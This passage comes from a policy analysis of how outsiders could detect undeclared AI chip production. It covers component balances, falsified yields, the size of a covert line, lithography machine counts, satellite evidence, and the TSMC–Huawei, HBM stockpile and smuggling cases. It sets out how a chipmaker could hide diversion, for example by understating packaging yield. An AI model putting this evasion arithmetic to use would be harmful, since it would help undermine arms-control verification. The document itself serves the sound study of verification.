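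Stocks of parts and unfinished chips also add to the residual. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's and AMD's stocks from their balance sheets, but it can't do this for Google and Amazon, whose outside partners hold the unfinished chips. It therefore probably underestimates how much memory Google's and Amazon's chips used, and some of the HBM that looks unclaimed may have been in a partner's warehouse. AMD's reported inventory doesn't separate AI chips from server processors, so Epoch AI uses a range of 15% to 70% for the AI share.

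The calculation itself also has error. In the first quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's median estimate of CoWoS use was so close to its median estimate of supply that many of its simulations had the four designers using more than TSMC could process. That is impossible, so those simulations either underestimated supply or overestimated use. An error of the same size in the other direction would look like several thousand wafers had gone to hidden chips.

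Epoch AI has more confidence in the annual residuals than in the quarterly ones. It treats the annual residuals as probably real but says their composition is uncertain. A sudden change can still be informative. For example, the HBM residual jumped in late 2024, and reports of Chinese stockpiling explained the jump. But in a normal year, the balance can show that some supply is unaccounted for, but not whether anyone has hidden chips.

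### Hiding chips in the yield

A maker can also hide chips without creating any residual, by lying about how many of them failed.

Yields for processor dies at the most advanced nodes typically range from 50% to 85%, according to Epoch AI, and larger dies have lower yields. Suppose a maker's actual yield is 70% but it reports 60%. For every 100 chips it declares, it has enough working dies for about 17 more. Outsiders who believe the reported yield would calculate that the declared chips used all of the wafers, so the logic balance would show nothing unusual.

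A false die yield wouldn't explain the packaging and memory that the extra dies still need, so it is most useful to a cheat who has another way to package the dies, or whose extra packages and memory are small enough to fall within the normal error. A false packaging yield works better because packaging yield appears in all three formulas. Each package that the maker falsely reports as ruined accounts for its own dies, memory and space on a CoWoS wafer. All three balances would agree with the declaration, so comparing them wouldn't expose the lie.

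A maker could hide a diversion by slightly understating its packaging yield. Adding Epoch AI's median estimates for the first three quarters of 2025 to Voronoi's figure for the fourth gives about 8.9 million H100e for Nvidia. If a maker declared that much output and had a true yield of 97%, it could hide 145,000 H100e by claiming a yield of about 95.5%. Both yields are within the 95–99% range that Epoch AI considers normal for the older type of CoWoS. A maker that achieved 99% and claimed 95% could hide 4.2 chips for every 100 it declared. With a declared output of 8.9 million H100e, that would be about 375,000 H100e, enough for two and a half Grok 4 runs.

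Recording working chips as scrap after final testing has the same effect, because a finished chip that fails its last test has used as many components as one that passes. To detect this, outsiders would need to inspect the scrap or trust someone who had.

Diversion is easiest to hide in a new product, because yields usually start low and improve as engineers fix problems. The type of CoWoS used in Blackwell chips had poor yields until late 2024, when a change to one of the masks (the patterns that define its wiring) solved the main problem. Epoch AI assumes that yields kept improving through 2025 but stayed below those of the older type. If a maker claimed an unusually bad start for its next chip, the claim would therefore have a precedent. Outsiders would have more reason to doubt a claim that yields were still falling two years later.

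TSMC and the chip designers don't disclose yields for individual AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates them from chip specifications, analysts' reports and the press. Executives sometimes say whether yields are rising or falling. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors in 2026 that better yields and costs would keep profit margins on its AI chips close to those on its other semiconductors. Comments like this could contradict a claim that yields had collapsed, but not one that misstated them by one or two percentage points.

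Profit margins don't help much either. If a B300's die yield really fell from 70% to 60%, the logic in each working chip would cost about $170 more. The chip sells for about $43,000, so Nvidia's margin would fall by 0.4 percentage points, and an ordinary change in prices could easily hide that. A maker that records good chips as scrap also spreads the cost of all its chips over the smaller number it declares, so its reported cost per chip would rise just as an honest maker's would if its yield fell.

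## How large a separate hidden line would show?

A chipmaker that can't hide enough chips in false yield figures could build a separate, undeclared production line. The line would only need to be very small by industry standards, so it would leave fewer traces than a large one.

### The size of the line

Repeating Grok 4's training run in 100 days would take 145,000 H100e, or 58,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. TSMC makes the B300's dies on a 4-nanometre-class process, a version of its 5-nanometre generation, and one wafer is enough for about 17 chips. A hidden line that matched TSMC's yields would have to process about 3,400 wafers, or 284 a month for a year.

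Chinese plants make AI chips on a 7-nanometre-class process, which gives less computing power per wafer. Huawei's 910C has two processor dies and counts as about 0.77 H100e at Epoch AI's conversion rates, or about 0.38 per die. Huawei doesn't publish how many dies fit on a wafer or how many of them work. If 80 fit (which implies a die of about 665 square millimetres) and 40% work, one wafer supplies 32 good dies, or 12.3 H100e. The line would then need about 980 wafers a month. A yield of 20% would double that number, and a yield of 60% would cut it to about 650.

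The table applies the same rates to other possible goal quantities and gives the line a year to make the chips.

| Hidden output (H100e) | What the chips could do | Wafers a month, 4 nm class | Wafers a month, 7 nm class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290 | Reach 10²⁴ operations in 100 days | Less than 1 | 2 |
| 48,000 | Match Grok 4 after a year of better algorithms | 94 | 325 |
| 145,000 | Repeat Grok 4's run in 100 days | 284 | 980 |
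| 1,000,000 | Add 10% to a stock of 10 million H100e | 1,960 | 6,800 |

The smallest quantity takes seven wafers in total at 4 nanometres, or 24 at 7 nanometres. Chip plants usually carry wafers in boxes of 25, so either batch would fit in one box.

The hidden line would produce less than half a per cent as many wafers as one commercial 5-nanometre plant. TSMC sold about 2.2 million wafers of the 5-nanometre generation in 2025, or 180,000 a month, based on its revenue and Epoch AI's assumed prices. According to the notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, probably only two or three plants run this process, so each makes roughly 60,000–90,000 wafers a month.

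Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody can build a covert plant for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and too complex. The arithmetic suggests that the plant could be small, but it would still be complex. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites OECD figures of more than 1,000 process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. A line making 284 wafers a month needs nearly every type of machine and chemical that a giant plant needs, only less of each. It also needs engineers who constantly adjust the process. New chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature, as *The Closing Window* (2026) points out, so a newcomer would struggle to build a secret line of any size. A company that already runs a working process would find it much easier, because it could copy the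 process in a second building.

### Counting EUV machines

Lithography machines use light to print each layer of a chip's circuits onto the wafer. The most advanced are ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines. The current standard model processes up to 230 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

At full speed, that is about 166,000 exposures in a 30-day month. Maintenance and slower exposures reduce this, so suppose the machine achieves half. Each wafer needs one exposure for every layer that uses EUV light. If a 4-nanometre-class chip has 15 such layers, one machine can support about 5,500 wafers a month, or 2.8 million H100e a year. That is 19 times what the Grok 4 run takes, and the line of 284 wafers a month would use the machine for only a day and a half each month. With 25 layers, the machine could still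 support 1.7 million H100e a year.

An outsider's count of EUV machines therefore has to be exact. If the world had 300 in service and the count had a standard deviation of 1%, or three machines, the usual detection threshold would be about ten machines. Ten machines could print the dies for 28 million H100e a year, more than twice what the industry sold in 2025. An exact count is at least possible, because machines are separate objects, like the sealed fuel assemblies that nuclear inspectors count one by one.

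ASML publishes how many machines it sells each year. The table's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from ASML's *Annual Report 2025*, and those for the latest quarter come from Tom's Hardware. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older kind and use light of a longer wavelength.

| Period | EUV machines | DUV machines, all types | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 44 | 374 | 418 |
| 2025 | 48 | 279 | 327 |
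| July–September 2026 | 17 | 104 | 121 |

Few companies buy EUV machines, and the press follows their orders closely. The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* reports that Samsung ordered about 20 for a single plant in Pyeongtaek, and that SK Hynix has committed 11.9 trillion won to machines for its sites at Cheongju and Yongin. Lapedus writes in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* that TSMC will probably take nearly half of the standard EUV machines ASML sells in 2027. TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026) counts ten machines of the newest type, High-NA, in operation at four customers, with three more being shipped or installed.

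The public record is still too imprecise to reveal one missing machine. The Korea Herald reports that ASML produces about 70 EUV machines a year, 22 more than it sold in 2025. ASML's plan to make about 65 standard machines in 2026 may explain the difference, but an outsider who applied the newspaper's figure to 2025 would have looked for machines that never existed. The number of machines also doesn't determine how much they can print. In 2025 ASML upgraded many machines that customers already owned, so some plants gained capacity that doesn't appear in the unit count.

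ASML would probably notice if one of its EUV machines disappeared. Each one weighs 180 tons, has more than 100,000 components, costs $200–300 million, and needs spare parts and trained engineers to keep running. But ASML doesn't publish where each machine is, so outsiders would learn of the loss only if the company, a government or an employee revealed it.

The count is simplest for China. ASML has never sold an EUV machine there, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*, so any evidence of one in a Chinese plant would be suspicious on its own.

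### DUV machines and ordinary chips

A cheat can also make AI chips without EUV. Chinese plants print the finest layers of their 7-nanometre-class chips by exposing each one several times with immersion machines, the most advanced kind of DUV machine.

If each wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, the hidden line of 980 wafers a month would need about 39,000 exposures a month. ASML's next immersion machine will process 330 wafers an hour, and a machine that averaged a third of that speed could make about 79,000 exposures a month. The hidden line would use about half of one such machine's time, though it would also need older machines for the less demanding layers. One immersion machine working all year could support production of about 290,000 H100e, enough for two Grok 4 training runs.

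Here too, outsiders would have to account for individual machines, but with far less information. Estimates of how many DUV machines China bought in 2025 can differ by dozens because of one ambiguous percentage. Tom's Hardware says that 33% of ASML's machines went to China that year, which would be about 108. Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing* gives 33% as China's share of ASML's revenue from machine sales. EUV machines made up 48% of that revenue and none went to China, so if Zacks is right, Chinese buyers accounted for 63% of the rest. At average prices, that would be about 177 DUV machines.

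Zacks' reading looks more likely, because Tom's Hardware describes the regional figures for 2026 as shares of equipment sales. If it is right, an outsider who chose the other reading would have missed about 70 machines. About 30 of those could have printed advanced chips if the mix was the same as in the third quarter of 2026, when 45 of the 104 DUV machines were immersion machines. Those 30 machines could support nearly 9 million H100e a year, about two-thirds of what the industry sold in 2025.

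Even a correct total of the machines in China would not show whether any of them make undeclared AI chips, because the machines also have legitimate uses there. In Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'* (2026), ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, attributes Chinese demand to mainstream logic chips, memory and new plants, and expects China to provide about 20% of ASML's machine revenue in 2026. An immersion machine that prints ordinary chips for most of the month can print AI dies for the rest of it. Outsiders could detect this from equipment data only if they knew what every plant makes and how many exposures each product needs.

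The second-hand trade makes lithography machines harder to count. ASML (2026) lists 27 used machines among its 2025 sales, but other owners can sell machines without going through the company. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that Chinese plants have upgraded older DUV machines through the grey market. Customs statistics can show when a country's imports of lithography machines jump, but they don't name the plant that receives each one. Some imported machines may never be used to make chips for sale. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of chipmaking tools, partly to equip its plants and partly to take apart and copy.

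Machines made in China appear in neither ASML's sales nor the import figures. In March 2025 SiCarrier, a little-known state-backed toolmaker, showed 13 types of chipmaking equipment at a trade fair, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. Chinese company records list a Shenzhen city investment firm as its only owner. The US Commerce Department lists "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" among SiCarrier's other names, according to the newsletter Sinocities. DIGITIMES writes that one Chinese plant reportedly uses only SiCarrier tools. Import data would not show that plant's capacity.

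### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. It could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, according to Asia Times (2025). The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor, and TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* says that its builders made it much bigger than ASML's version to get more light out of it. Huawei coordinated thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes across the country. Despite the project's size, the public didn't learn of the prototype until most of a year after the team finished it in early 2025. According to the copy of the Reuters report on SemiWiki, the information came from people with knowledge of the work, and the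 government effort had lasted six years. In April 2025, when the prototype was reportedly complete, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, was still saying that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

Fouquet may still be right, because generating EUV light is a long way from making chips with it. On 7 October 2026, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* that Huawei's Richard Yu had confirmed that China was developing EUV machines. He gave no completion date. The optics are a major obstacle, because Chinese firms have struggled to match the precision of those Carl Zeiss makes for ASML.

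Experts who doubt the Chinese programme are mostly thinking of commercial production. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told The Korea Herald that a one-off demonstration was possible but that a machine for high-volume manufacturing was unlikely within the next decade. A hidden line would need a machine that could do more than a one-off demonstration but less than high-volume manufacturing. At 284 wafers a month and 15 EUV layers per wafer, it would make about 4,300 exposures a month, or six an hour.

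Low speed alone would not stop a small secret line, so a machine too slow to sell might be enough. In the autumn of 2026 the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that it claims produces more than 15 watts, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. ASML reached about 250 watts in 2018 and 2019. If a 250-watt machine handles 115 wafers an hour, half of today's best rate, and speed falls in proportion to power, a 15-watt source would allow about seven wafers an hour. The actual rate would be lower, because Langdao seems to have measured the power where the light originates, whereas ASML measures what remains further along. Nobody outside the company has verified the claim, and Langdao displayed the source switched off.

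### What a building reveals

Satellite images can reveal a large new plant early. ASML expects monthly world demand to grow by an average of 780,000 wafers each year until 2030, equivalent to thirteen new plants a year that each make 60,000 wafers a month. Observers would therefore find many legitimate construction sites and have to work out what each one was for.

Three plants in Guanlan, a suburb of Shenzhen, show how hard that can be. Builders started work there in 2022, and by 2023 Huawei was rumoured to be involved in five chip plants, according to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*. In May 2025 the *Financial Times* compared satellite images from 2022 and the previous month, which showed how quickly the site had grown, according to The Asia Business Daily's *FT: Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen*. To find out who ran the plants, the newspaper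 relied on people familiar with them and on visits to the area. It concluded that one belonged to Huawei, one to SiCarrier and one to SwaySure, a memory company.

DIGITIMES's sources think the plant the *Financial Times* attributed to Huawei was probably SwaySure's. So three years after construction began, reporters with satellite images and inside sources could not agree on whether a very large factory belonged to a memory company or to China's leading designer of AI chips. Sinocities notes that the *Financial Times* expected Huawei's plant to make both phone and AI processors. Even if the newspaper identified the owner correctly, satellite images can't show how the plant divides its wafers between the two.

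A line of 980 wafers a month wouldn't need a building of that size. It might fit inside part of a research centre, and DIGITIMES counts ten Huawei research sites in Shenzhen, Dongguan and Qingdao. Nothing in the reporting suggests that any of them contains a secret line, but an outsider couldn't rule it out from overhead images.

A line making 284 wafers a month would probably draw less power than the smallest data centres that satellites reliably detect. If a plant making 60,000 wafers a month draws 200 megawatts, the line would proportionally draw about one megawatt. Clean-room ventilation and the EUV machine would probably raise that to several megawatts. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment.

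At the same ratio, a data centre with 145,000 H100e would draw about 145 megawatts, or somewhat less with newer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a covert plant to remain easier to find than the data centre that uses its chips. That seems right for a goal quantity of 290 H100e, which would draw only 0.3 megawatts, less than almost any working chip plant. But for a training run like Grok 4's, the data centre would be easier to find, at least by its electricity use.

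*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests watching for the construction of new plants, and using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that closed ones stay closed. Power data are better suited to checking closed plants, because a large plant that was secretly running would draw far more power than an idle one. Power data can't show what a working plant makes, since its machines use much the same power whether the wafer holds phone processors or AI dies.

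Water is an even weaker clue. A small line would use little compared with an industrial district. Chip plants of every kind need large amounts, so heavy use wouldn't point to an advanced one. The variety of chemicals a site buys might reveal more than the quantity. A site that bought small amounts of hundreds of specialised materials, including the light-sensitive coatings and masks that only EUV machines use, would look like an advanced chip line. But research laboratories also buy this way, and suppliers don't publish their customers' orders.

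A purchase can raise suspicion when its stated purpose doesn't make sense. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* gives an example from Syria, whose atomic energy agency bought large quantities of the mineral barite between 2002 and 2006. Syria said hospitals needed it to shield radiation therapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. The Syrian agency stopped the deliveries after a building at Dair Alzour was destroyed. IAEA inspectors later concluded that the building was very likely a secret reactor. The inspectors had the shipping documents, which the public would rarely see. They could also test surfaces for stray particles of nuclear material, but a chip line leaves no obvious equivalent.

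People may be the most likely source of a warning. Scher and Thiergart think that secretly building a chip supply chain would be very difficult, and that international rules with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect one. The Shenzhen prototype and the Guanlan plants became widely known partly because people talked. A project with thousands of engineers includes many people who could talk. A copy of an existing line might need far fewer staff, most of whom would already work for the company, so there might be no unusual job advertisements.

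*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, says satellite images and intelligence can help a state understand another state's activities in broad terms, such as its investment in computing or power. This seems to match what outsiders learned about Guanlan. They could see a large complex under construction, but a line making a few hundred wafers a month would be a small detail within it.

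### Packaging and memory

A hidden line that prints good dies still has to package them and attach memory. The 58,000 B300s would need about 330 packaging wafers a month, about half a per cent of TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that no other company matches TSMC's packaging in scale and yield, but a cheat needs little scale and could tolerate a poor yield. If half of the packages failed, the line would need twice as many dies, which would still take fewer than 600 logic wafers a month. The failures would also waste memory, which is harder to replace than the dies.

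The 58,000 chips would need too little HBM for the purchase to show in public estimates, but the supplier would know who bought it. Making the memory secretly would require another line, with its own machines, engineers and process for stacking the memory dies. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei wants to make processor dies and memory and do its own packaging. If it succeeds, outsiders will have fewer chances to notice a hidden line in China, because the purchases will no longer go through foreign suppliers.

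A cheat could also use memory bought openly before an agreement began. Making enough 910Cs to equal 145,000 H100e would take about 1.5 million memory stacks, at eight per chip. That is roughly a fifth of what Epoch AI estimates Samsung shipped to Chinese customers in December 2024. Outsiders who knew about such a stockpile could subtract the stacks in declared chips, but would have to treat the rest as available to a hidden line.

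## What have known cases of hidden chip supply shown?

Nobody can test the thresholds on a real violation, because no agreement limits chip production yet. The closest substitutes come from US export controls, which give Chinese buyers a reason to hide where their chips and memory come from. Outsiders now know the rough size of three such flows: processor dies that TSMC made and Huawei received, memory that Chinese companies stockpiled in late 2024, and Nvidia chips smuggled into China.

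### TSMC's dies inside Huawei's chips

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, found that TSMC had made the Ascend 910B processor in at least one of Huawei's best AI accelerators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). TSMC and Huawei both say they have done no business with each other since September 2020, when US sanctions cut Huawei off. The processor's die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the cryptocurrency-equipment maker Bitmain. TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo, the Taipei Times (2024) reported.

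Sophgo denied any part in it, saying it had "never been engaged in any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei" (Sun, 2024, *Sophgo Responds to U.S. Chip Export Restrictions, Denies Business Ties with Huawei*). The United States blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025 (Verdict), but public accounts of its role still rely largely on unnamed sources.

Estimates of the number of dies came months after the teardown. Government officials put it at more than 2 million, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND put it at nearly 3 million, according to The Japan Times (2025). Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) give 2.9 million in the SemiAnalysis article *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, from about $500 million of wafers that Huawei bought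 through Sophgo.

The $500 million may not be an independent estimate. A week earlier, Reuters had reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more under a rule that allows fines of up to twice the value of the illegal sales, according to BusinessWorld's *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*. Patel and colleagues may simply have halved the $1 billion. Still, the figure is plausible. About 80 of these dies fit on a wafer. If 60% of them worked, TSMC used about 60,000 wafers, and $500 million works out to about $8,300 per wafer, roughly half the price of one from the newer 5-nanometre process.

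Patel and colleagues think the dies were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, which contain two dies each. At Epoch AI's conversion rates, that is about 1.1 million H100e. CSIS's count allows for only 1 million 910Cs. Its industry sources said that about a quarter of 910Cs fail during packaging, which would leave about 580,000 H100e. By these estimates, the dies could supply four to seven clusters, each able to repeat Grok 4's training run in 100 days. The clusters would probably perform worse in practice, because DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, reportedly found Ascend chips unattractive for training.

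TSMC's revenue, the obvious public proxy, was about $90 billion in 2024, including roughly $13 billion from 7-nanometre wafers. If all $500 million of sales fell in that year, they made up 0.6% of total revenue and about 4% of 7-nanometre revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* dates production to 2023 and 2024, so the share in either year was probably smaller. To detect $500 million reliably, an outsider would have had to match 7-nanometre revenue to known customers with an error of about 1% (one standard deviation). For comparison, Epoch AI's and SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many 3-nanometre wafers TSMC shipped in 2025 differ by 8%.

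TSMC apparently booked the sales under Sophgo's name, so even complete data on its sales by customer would have pointed to Sophgo rather than Huawei. TSMC's packaging figures would not have helped either, because Huawei received dies that still needed packaging. The strongest evidence was in the orders, which the public couldn't see. TechSpot argues that TSMC should have been suspicious when a small company known mainly for its links to Bitmain ordered a large, expensive AI die.

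Outsiders might instead have checked whether SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that makes Huawei's chips, could have produced so many dies itself. By CSIS's figures, SMIC was processing about 20,000 7-nanometre wafers a month, and a yield of 20% gives 16 working Ascend dies per wafer. If SMIC had used all of those wafers for Ascend dies, it could have made 320,000 a month and matched the whole TSMC supply in nine months. SMIC used most of this capacity for other chips, so Huawei's total might have looked high, but a capacity check could not have ruled it out.

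The teardown identified the manufacturer but not how many chips were made, when they were made or how they reached Huawei. heise online's *Surprise* gave three possible explanations at the time: Huawei was using stock from before the 2020 cut-off, TSMC was still supplying it directly or through someone else, or SMIC had copied TSMC's technology unusually well. Huawei denied ever having launched the 910B.

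After the teardown, details became public quickly. Asia Times dates the TechInsights report to 9 October, the first news of a US investigation to 18 October and Sophgo's denial to 27 October. But if TSMC started making the dies in early 2023, it had already been supplying them for up to 21 months, and outsiders didn't learn the approximate quantity until several months later.

TechInsights (2025) completed its first analyses of the 910C in August 2025 and found that it also contained a TSMC die. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC said this was the same die TechInsights had examined in 2024, not newer production. It is hard to date a supply from a teardown because old stock and a new secret supply of the same design could look much alike.

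The closest equivalent to the Huawei case under a production agreement would be a declared plant that records AI dies as phone processors. The plant would report its revenue and wafer totals correctly and misstate only what the dies were. Huawei's chips were easier to discover than a treaty violator's might be, because Huawei sold them and TechInsights could get one. A state that kept every hidden chip in its own data centres would avoid that risk.

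### The memory stockpile of late 2024

Huawei's dies also needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A 910B has four HBM stacks and a 910C has eight, so the mix that Patel and colleagues describe would need 11.6 million stacks. SemiAnalysis estimates that China had obtained 13 million, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. That includes the 7 million shipped in December 2024, after the US announced controls on HBM but before they took full effect. The purchases were legal at the time.

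Epoch AI later found what looks like the same stockpile in its component balance. For the last quarter of 2024, it could not attribute $2.65 billion of an estimated $7.5 billion of HBM, or about 36%, to the four main US designers. It values the December shipments at $1.3–1.7 billion, assuming that each stack held 16 gigabytes, which would account for half to two-thirds of the unattributed HBM. If each stack held 24 gigabytes, the shipments would be worth $2.0–2.5 billion and would account for nearly all of it.

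Epoch AI considers 36% too large to be noise, and that seems right. But the share had been about that large all year. The four designers used roughly 64–68% of the supply in each quarter of 2024, leaving 32–36%. Only the dollar value jumped, from about $1.6–1.8 billion in the third quarter to $2.65 billion in the fourth, and most of that increase would be expected in a market that grew by half.

Suppose an outsider had calculated these residuals promptly, had heard nothing about stockpiling, and expected no leftover memory. The HBM balance for 2025 implied a standard deviation of about 6% of the market, and the estimate for a single quarter is probably less certain. At 6%, the outsider's threshold for raising an alarm would have been about $740 million, far below the actual residual of $2.65 billion. The same test would also have flagged every other quarter of 2024, although companies outside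 the four were free to buy HBM.

An outsider who treated the earlier quarters as normal would have seen nothing unusual. Assuming 34% was left over, the middle of the year's range, they would have expected a residual of $2.55 billion. The actual residual was $100 million higher, well within the margin of error.

Outsiders could have seen the stockpiling most clearly one quarter later, after it had stopped, when the residual fell to 15% of supply, or about $940 million. At the same 6% error, any change of more than about $1 billion between those two quarters would have been suspicious, and the residual fell by $1.7 billion. But HBM shipments reportedly shrank across the whole market that quarter, and the quarterly figures depend on uncertain estimates of each supplier's market share.

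Companies had published the results needed for this calculation by the spring of 2025, but CSIS's sources had already described the stockpile. They said Huawei had enough HBM, mostly from Samsung, for at least a year of production. Epoch AI's balance, published in 2026, helped confirm the scale. Without the earlier reports, an outsider would have known that someone other than the four designers was buying a lot of memory, but not who or why.

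News of the planned HBM controls leaked in August 2024, four months before they took effect, and Chinese companies used the time to buy HBM. Negotiations over an agreement on chip production would probably last longer than four months and give states the same opportunity to stock up on memory legally.

A smaller trade that began after the ban left a clearer public trace. Patel and colleagues allege that CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's sole HBM distributor in Greater China, sent memory to the chip design firm Faraday. A contractor then attached the memory to a cheap logic die, apparently with weak solder so that Chinese buyers could remove it. This was technically legal because the ban covered HBM sold on its own but not HBM inside a sufficiently weak chip.

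Revenue at CoAsia, a distributor, rose sharply in early 2025. SemiAnalysis says it disclosed the scheme privately in late January, about a month after the ban took full effect, and later made it public. By September it believed the trade had stopped, because CoAsia's revenue had returned to normal. SemiAnalysis may have learned of the trade elsewhere and used the accounts only to confirm it. Still, the trade visibly changed CoAsia's accounts while it was going on, probably because the extra sales were large compared with the company's ordinary business. Sales to Sophgo were too small a part of TSMC's business to visibly change its accounts.

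### Estimates of smuggled chips

Smuggling isn't undeclared production, but attempts to measure it show how accurately outsiders can estimate something that people are hiding.

In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an early guess that smugglers would bring hundreds of restricted chips into China that year, or perhaps a few thousand. For 2024, CNAS researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated about 140,000 chips by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the estimated sales of each.

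Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods. One adds up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, discounts doubtful cases and scales up for undiscovered ones. The other follows CNAS in estimating sales within China. C4ADS, a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, instead looked for individual purchases and shipments. It lists 56 restricted chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutions for $1.7 million, and 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth $13.4 million (C4ADS, 2026). The purchases averaged about $30,000 a chip, and at that price the shipments would have contained roughly 440 chips.

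| Estimate | Method | Period | Central figure | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Sellers × sales per seller | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| Epoch AI | Known cases scaled up, blended with sales in China | 2024 | 169,000 chips | 66,000–440,000 |
| Epoch AI | Same | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million |
| C4ADS | Count of documented purchases and shipments | 2023 to January 2026 | About 500 chips | None given |

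Epoch AI's interval for 2024 falls within CNAS's, but this is weak confirmation because the top of CNAS's interval is 40 times its bottom, so almost any serious estimate would fit. The two estimates also share inputs, since Epoch AI took its range for the number of sellers in 2024 from CNAS and generally used CNAS's range for sales per seller. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated 452,000 H100e through 2025, but he also started from the CNAS figure.

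C4ADS's count is a minimum, so it is consistent with any of these totals. It is about a thousandth of the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in through 2025. C4ADS also examined the ownership of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, but did not count those imports as smuggled.

Epoch AI found allegations covering about 282,000 H100e, and two cases make up almost 90% of that. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, and reporters have questioned what happened to some of Megaspeed's chips. Neither set of allegations is proven, and Epoch AI allows that possibly none of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China.

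To estimate total smuggling from the known cases, Epoch AI had to guess what share had been detected. Its median guess is 25%, with a 90% interval of 10–80% (a footnote gives 10–60%), based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The known cases would imply a total eight times larger at 10% detection than at 80%, and Epoch AI says the evidence isn't enough to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

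Epoch AI averages the two estimates, which produces a narrower interval than either method alone. The top of the interval is about nine times the bottom for known cases and ten times for sales in China, but only 5.5 times for the average, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. This interval may be too narrow, because some of the same smugglers appear in the evidence for both estimates, and a misunderstanding about them could affect both. Even if the interval is right, the earlier detection rule implies that true smuggling would have to be 5.5 times a claimed figure before this method could reliably show that the claim was too low.

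Experts also underestimated how much smuggling was possible. In 2023, CNAS estimated that a determined effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year, though some of its simulations gave hundreds of thousands. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 is 169,000 smuggled chips. According to CSIS, large operations were under way by early 2024, and by mid-2024 reporters had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

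Nvidia's accounts contained a possible but misleading sign of smuggling. In the year to January 2025, customers in Singapore were billed for 18% of its revenue, but goods shipped there accounted for only 2%. Nvidia earned about $102 billion that year from AI computing products alone, so the gap of 16 percentage points was worth at least $16 billion, or more than 500,000 chips at $30,000 each. That is above the top of Epoch AI's interval for smuggling to China in 2024. Treating the whole gap as smuggling would therefore have wrongly implicated many buyers who had only paid through a Singapore office.

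A narrower comparison was more informative. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found servers and racks equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. This gap is also a residual, but it covers one company and objects that people can count. The public learned of it through Bloomberg's reporting, and calculating it required Nvidia's own checks as well as import figures.

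Random inspections could make such counts systematic. CNAS calculates the number needed as:

inspections = ln(1 − probability of finding a missing chip) ÷ ln(1 − missing chips ÷ registered chips)

If 10,000 chips were missing from a register of a million, 229 random inspections would have a 90% chance of finding at least one gap. Smugglers have tried to defeat such checks by putting the serial numbers of servers they had sent to China on other machines.

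### How the supply came to light

The table compares the cases, with the alleged CoAsia trade on its own line. The delay is the time from the start of supply to the first public exposure or, for CoAsia, to SemiAnalysis's private disclosure.

| Hidden supply | Size | Public figure that might have shown it | What revealed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies that reached Huawei | 580,000–1.1 million H100e | TSMC's revenue | A teardown | Up to about 21 months |
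| HBM stockpile | Enough for about 1.2 million H100e | HBM residual | Industry sources and analysts | Months |
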